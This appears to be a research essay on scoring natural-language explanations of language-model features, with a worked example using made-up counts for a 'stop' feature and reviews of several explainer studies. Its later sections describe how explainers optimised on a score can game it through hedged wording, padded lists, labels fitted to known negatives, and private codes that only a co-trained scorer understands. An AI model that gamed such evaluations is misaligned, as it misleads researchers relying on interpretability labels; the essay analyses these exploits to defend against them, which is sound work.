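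Testing an explanation only on when the feature fires is reasonable for some uses. Someone who uses a feature to pick out transcripts for review, as Anthropic did, needs to know when it fires. "Tourism" is a good description for that purpose even though steering the feature produces "Malibu". An intervention can also fail because another feature has the same effect or because the researcher chose the wrong strength, and neither means the input description is wrong.

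But as Guo and colleagues point out, researchers often find features through their activations and then use them to change a model's behaviour. A correct description of a feature's inputs isn't enough for that. When Liu and colleagues had a language model choose steering features from descriptions of both inputs and outputs, the steering results were 23% better than without selection, averaged over different numbers of features kept.

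A description of a feature's inputs shouldn't lose marks for failing to predict an effect, and a high input score shouldn't count as evidence about effects. A label like "tourism" could mean either "fires on mentions of tourism" or "makes the model write about tourism", and these claims need different tests. If readers can choose between them after seeing the results, the label is harder to refute.

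## What scoring procedure follows, and can it be gamed?

Published studies supply most of the parts for a score that favours specific, correct explanations: a strictly proper scoring rule, test windows that can expose a bad label, and baselines that show whether the label made a difference. The procedure below combines these parts, though nobody appears to have tested the combination. The worked example again uses made-up counts for the "stop" feature.

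### The procedure

1. Fix the candidate explanations before drawing any test windows, and include a broader version of each. Leave out every window that an explainer has seen.
2. Divide the collection into active windows, hard negatives and other inactive windows. Count as a hard negative any inactive window that closely resembles an active one or that a candidate seems to cover. Record the size of each group and draw a random sample from it.
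3. Give the scorer one explanation, the feature's base rate and the sampled windows, and ask how probable it is that the feature is active in each. Correct these probabilities with a single curve, fitted beforehand on other features and used for every explanation.
4. Repeat step 3 without an explanation, then with explanations that belong to other features.
5. Calculate the score, and report the results on hard negatives separately.
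6. Repeat the test with new samples and a second scorer, and give an interval.

The scorer always gets the base rate because an explainer could otherwise raise any label's score by adding "rarely active". The windows have no marks around particular tokens. As Chen notes, SAEBench also runs detection this way, and without marks, a rule that counts them can't distinguish between windows.

The score, in bits, is

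G − B − L

G is the information gain over the base rate. To compute it, we multiply the gain on each sampled window by the size of its group, divide by the number of windows sampled from that group, and add up the results. This restores the natural rates.

B is the scorer's gain in step 4 without an explanation or its gain with the wrong ones, whichever is larger. If both gains are negative, B is zero, because an explanation shouldn't earn credit for the damage a wrong one does. B is the same for every explanation of a feature, so it can't change their ranking, but it can show that the scorer didn't need any of them.

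L is the length of the explanation, at 12 bits per word as before. G grows with the size of the collection but L doesn't, so researchers have to fix that size in advance.

Reweighting can't make the precision estimate reliable if a test has too few inactive texts. EleutherAI's original detection test used 50 active texts and 20 random inactive ones. For a feature active in 1% of texts, each inactive text would have to count almost 250 times as much as an active one. A single false positive would then lower the estimated precision of an explanation with perfect recall from 100% to 17%.

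### Scoring the "stop" explanations

Suppose that explanations of other features were correct for half of the windows they covered. The correction curve then gives a probability of 50% to windows that the scorer marks as covered by an explanation and, say, 0.2% to the rest. Suppose also that the scorer gains 20 bits without an explanation. The table shows the result if the scorer reads all 10,000 windows.

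| Explanation | G | B | L | Score | Average probability, active windows | Average probability, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 590 | 20 | 60 | 510 | 45% | 2% |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 380 | 20 | 36 | 324 | 50% | 50% |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 281 | 20 | 36 | 225 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Vacuous: English text | −9,192 | 20 | 24 | −9,236 | 50% | 50% |

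The shared curve helps separate the specific explanation from the broad one. The broad one would gain 483 bits if probabilities were fitted to each explanation separately, but it gains only 380 with the shared curve because it is right less often than the curve predicts. "English text" again gets a huge penalty because the scorer takes it literally. If the scorer ignored it, the score would be −44.

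The last two columns show why results on hard negatives should be reported separately. The broad explanation has a respectable total of 324 bits, but the scorer can't use it to tell active windows from inactive ones that contain "stop". A reader who needs the feature to make that distinction should reject the explanation. A high score also doesn't show that the explanation fits only this feature, since an adequate explanation may fit many other features, as McCann argues.

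### Reading fewer windows

A scorer can read a sample of the 10,000 windows. Suppose it reads 50 of the 100 active ones, 100 of the 300 hard negatives and 50 of the 9,600 others. The specific explanation should then score about 186 bits more than the broad one, with a 95% interval of roughly ±67 bits. If the scorer instead sampled 200 windows uniformly from the whole collection, the interval would be about ±420 bits. Uniform sampling would take about 7,800 windows to narrow it to ±67.

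The saving is this large because a search for "stop" finds every window on which the two explanations disagree. No such search exists for a label about tone or topic. Each of the 50 ordinary windows represents 192 windows in the collection, so one unexpected false positive among them would lower the score by about 190 bits. Even if none of the 50 is a false positive, the label could apply to up to about 6% of the ordinary windows in the collection, or 576 of them.

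One remedy is to use a cheap model to predict which windows matter. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 study by Oikarinen and three co-authors, does this for explanations of neurons in image models. Labelling all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600, so the researchers wanted to estimate the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence from far fewer images. But a small uniform sample often contains no images of a rare concept.

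They therefore drew images with probability proportional to

|ā × c̄|

where ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ is a guess by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, at whether the concept is present. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. One draw in five is uniform, in case the guesses are wrong. Each image's weight is its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Because of the uniform draws, this weight can never exceed 5. The method needed about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

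The same idea should work for information gain. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, cites a general theorem that the best probability of sampling an item is proportional to the size of its contribution to the quantity being estimated. To compare two explanations, a researcher would mostly sample windows where a model that takes little compute predicts the explanations will disagree. The paper also reports that sampling by squared activation alone is a good substitute if no such model is available. For the "stop" feature, however, this would find the active windows but make irrelevant uses of "stop" no easier to find.

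### Human raters

The human raters in the 2026 study were wrong about 23% of the time. If three of them judge an image that doesn't show the concept, there is a 13% chance that at least two will say it does. For a concept present in 1% of images, a majority vote would produce about 15 false positives for every true positive.

The study's alternative is to calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the votes. With η for the error rate and β for the probability before any votes, the odds after y yes votes and n no votes are

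[β ÷ (1 − β)] × [(1 − η) ÷ η]^(y − n)

The study's uniform setting gives every image a prior probability of β = 5% of being positive. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the probability rises to 66% after three yes votes and 15% after two, and falls to 1.5% after one. A majority vote would count the image with two yes votes as a definite positive, despite its 15% probability. In the study, calculating probabilities cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Replacing the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate lowers the error further, but the result then depends partly on a model's output.

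Oikarinen and the same co-authors report that the two methods together cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations by a factor of about 40, from about $90,000 to $2,160, at the same accuracy. The 2025 version had estimated a factor of about 150, but it assumed that raters were wrong only 13% of the time and tested five neurons with them instead of ten. Savings could also differ for text features.

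At the same price of 0.4 cents per rating, three people could label the 200 "stop" windows for $2.40, though text may take longer to rate than pictures. A language model is much cheaper. Scoring the explanation, a broader version and both baselines takes 800 readings, which would cost about five cents per feature at the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated for yes-or-no scoring with Llama 70b. Scoring 100,000 features would therefore cost around $5,000, and a second scorer would double that. It makes sense to use models for all the features and people for a random sample.

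The ±67 bits cover only the uncertainty from the choice of windows. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores also change with the text collection and the wording of the explanation, so an accurate interval has to include repeated tests that vary these too.

### When correlation or F1 is enough

The full procedure is often unnecessary. In a uniform sample of 1,000 windows, the "stop" feature is active in about ten. The broad explanation produces about 30 false positives, while the specific one produces about one false positive and one miss. Plain F1 or correlation will almost certainly rank the two explanations correctly, although neither score will be precise with only ten active windows.

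This works for features that are active in at least about 1% of the texts. For a feature active in only 0.1%, it would take 10,000 texts to get ten active ones, and reading that many is enough work to justify sampling by group. If a computer can determine coverage exactly, as with regular expressions or dataset labels, sampling isn't needed, and the simplest choice is F1 or correlation over the whole collection.

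The log score is worth the extra effort when people will act on the probabilities, or when explanations include their own failure rates. Small loopholes matter more if researchers use the score to select or train explainers, because training will favor explainers that exploit them.

### Explainers that optimise a score

The same 2026 study suggests that explainers inherit the biases of whatever they optimise. Linear Explanations did best and was the only method fitted to the neuron's whole range of activation. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they used only the strongest activations and produced explanations that were too narrow. Even the best correlations averaged about 0.2.

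*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, was an early attempt to select explanations by score. It described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at about 4.6 cents each. For each neuron, an explainer model wrote 25 candidate descriptions and a simulator scored them on the 20 most strongly activating texts and five random ones. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest correlation, a method called best-of-k selection. They had first fine-tuned the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions of other neurons, a form of distillation. The fine-tuned model needed 50 candidates to reach a score that would have taken the original 150.

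On new texts, the winning descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. Some of the difference may come from the number of attempts, because the expert tried only three descriptions per neuron. Choi and colleagues included random texts to penalise broad descriptions, but five random texts are too few to expose most of them. The researchers did not measure specificity, and user trials convinced them that precise descriptions and a score based on precision were important.

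*SAEExplainer* goes further and trains an explainer model using the feature's own activations. The explainer receives a feature's direction and writes six candidate labels. Another model writes four texts from each label, and the label's reward is the strongest activation among those texts. The explainer then learns from pairs of labels through direct preference optimisation, which makes the label with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar training to explain reward models, which grade other models' answers.

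Taking the maximum over four texts is a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. If one in four texts about "the word 'stop'" activates the feature, at least one of the four sampled texts will activate it 68% of the time. The reward also ignores recall, so a narrower explanation like "'stop' after 'don't'" scores at least as well as the specific explanation.

Even so, the labels did become more specific. Three annotators read labels for 50 features and picked which of two similar texts activated each feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 features with *SAEExplainer*'s labels and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25. This is good evidence because people did the test and the wrong texts were hard negatives. But with labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training, they were right for 40.7. A stronger model can therefore provide most of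 the improvement over the default labels, and the remaining gap of three features could be due to chance.

A second measure counts collisions by taking the 10% of feature pairs whose directions are least alike and finding how many have labels among the 10% most alike. If labels were unrelated to directions, about 10% would. The figure was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for *SAEExplainer*'s. The default labels did worse than unrelated labels would, perhaps because different features get similar general descriptions.

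Optimising harder, by increasing the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, also had a drawback. Texts written from the labels activated the features more reliably, but the labels became less useful for identifying what the features do to the model's output. *SAEExplainer* attributes this to a preference for labels with a narrower meaning, and settles on six candidates.

*SAEVerbalizer* uses no reward from activations. It trains models to reproduce Neuronpedia labels after a language model has filtered out poor ones. The filter was needed because, of 200 features the researchers inspected, 155 had no coherent pattern among their strongest examples, and only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The filter scores each label from 1 to 5 for specificity and discards those below 4. A vague umbrella label gets at most 2. Lists pass only if their items describe one property,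 and at least seven of eight examples have to match.

The filter judges wording well but can't detect a clear label that is too broad, because it is given only texts that activate the feature. The final evaluation can't reliably detect one either, since its judge accepts labels that are broader or narrower than the reference. *SAEVerbalizer* therefore reports no measure of specificity, only selected cases. One label changed from "lasting, enduring, eternal states" to "forever", which fits the examples better. Another became "lively atmosphere", which may be too narrow because the feature also fires on "lively" in debates and music.

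### Hedged wording

One of *SAEExplainer*'s examples shows a possible exploit. The label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After training, the label was about shipbuilding and commissioning, "particularly for ships of the Royal Navy", and all of the texts written from it did. The phrase about the Royal Navy probably helped, but "particularly" leaves it unclear whether the label also covers other navies' ships.

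The proposed score can penalize a hedge like this only slightly. "The word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases" has seven words, for which the score deducts 84 bits. If the scorer happens to read it as the specific explanation, it scores 486, only 24 bits less than the clear version. If the scorer reads it as covering every "stop", it scores 276. Using two scorers and keeping the lower result penalizes the hedge more, provided they read it differently.

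Language models have seen many feature labels and may share a habit of guessing the narrow reading. A weak second scorer would also lower the scores of good labels. Banning hedges outright would be a mistake, because some are useful. For example, "nearly always after 'don't' or 'won't'" gives the scorer a frequency it can use.

### Long lists

When a label is a list, whoever writes the test texts has more triggers to pack into a sentence. *SAEExplainer*'s label for a feature about the programming language Dart names a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text written from it mentioned nearly all of them and produced an activation of 135.5, while the feature's highest activation in Neuronpedia's stored texts was 80.6. *SAEExplainer* presents this as a success. But such a high activation also suggests that the text was unlike anything that normally activates the feature,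 and it is little evidence of how well the list describes ordinary activations.

Natural windows remove that advantage, and with the length penalty, an item raises the score only if it captures enough active windows. A two-word item loses 24 bits for its length. With the probabilities in the table, each active window it captures adds about 8 bits, so it has to capture at least four. The penalty does less to keep labels short in larger collections. With a million windows, an item that captures one active window per 10,000 windows would capture about 100 and gain far more than 24 bits. A researcher who wants short labels at that scale also needs a fixed limit, such as the 15-token limit in *SAEVerbalizer*.

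Deleting one item at a time and scoring the rest shows which items contribute. For a list of six, this takes 1,200 extra readings of the "stop" sample and costs about eight cents. The test can't distinguish padding from a correct item that applies to none of the sampled windows, because neither appears to contribute.

### Phrases that only one scorer understands

Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns between descriptions and activations that people can't interpret, and so give high scores to labels that are less clear to a human reader. An explainer selected on that simulator's scores would favour such labels, even though their wording may look ordinary. For example, the simulator could learn to predict activations on legal citations from the label "formal descriptive context", which wouldn't suggest anything that specific to other readers.

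The risk is greater if the explainer and reader learn together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an internal state into text and another to rebuild the state from that text. They report that the texts read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training. But the models are trained to reconstruct the state accurately, and a private code could do that as well as plain English.

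A scorer that was not used in training can expose such a code. When Choi and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned simulator with an ordinary prompted model, the machine-written descriptions still scored higher than the expert's, 0.38 to 0.34. That is reassuring, but both simulators were Llama models. A simulator from another family would be a stronger check, though models trained on similar text may share some associations. Another check is to paraphrase the label, which should preserve its plain meaning but probably not a code.

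Human readers are the most direct defence against gaming, because the labels are for them. But they are slow, and crowdworkers may lack the knowledge to understand some labels. *SAEExplainer*, for example, produced labels about password hashing in PHP and the nuclear shell model. A label that is clear to a physicist could fail with a random sample of readers who don't know the physics, even if it isn't vague.

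### Labels fitted to the negatives

An explainer that has seen the test's negatives can exclude them one by one. For example, it might add "except in 'bus stop'" to the explanation "the word 'stop'". The clause adds 48 bits and saves only about one bit for each false positive it removes from the collection, so it has to remove at least 49 to improve the score. If the sample contains five bus stops, they represent only 15 windows in the collection, and the clause lowers the score. The clause would score much better on a test that gave every hard negative the same weight as an active window.

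If researchers find negatives by searching for the words in a label, an explainer can also make the test easier by rewording the label. For example, if it replaced "stop" with "requests not to cease", the search would find fewer irrelevant uses of "stop". Pooling the negatives found for all the candidate labels prevents this, as long as at least one candidate uses the plain word.

Picking the highest-scoring label can inflate its score even if no explainer has seen the test. Suppose 25 labels are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 34 bits. The highest-scoring label will then appear about 67 bits better than it is. Choosing the label on one sample and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation. For Choi and colleagues, scores dropped by an average of only 0.04 between the two samples.

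An explainer can learn to exploit a scoring method even when the final test uses fresh samples. *SAEExplainer* evaluated its explainer on new features with different prompts, but its automatic tests of when a feature fires all relied, like the training reward, on texts that a model wrote from the labels. Success on those tests partly shows that the explainer learned to write labels that are easy to turn into activating texts. The human test with similar inactive texts was less like the reward, so the improvement there is more convincing. For the same reason, the final test should find its hard negatives by a method not used in training, such as using neighbouring features if training used text similarity. Researchers will need another method once they train the next explainer on the results of that test.
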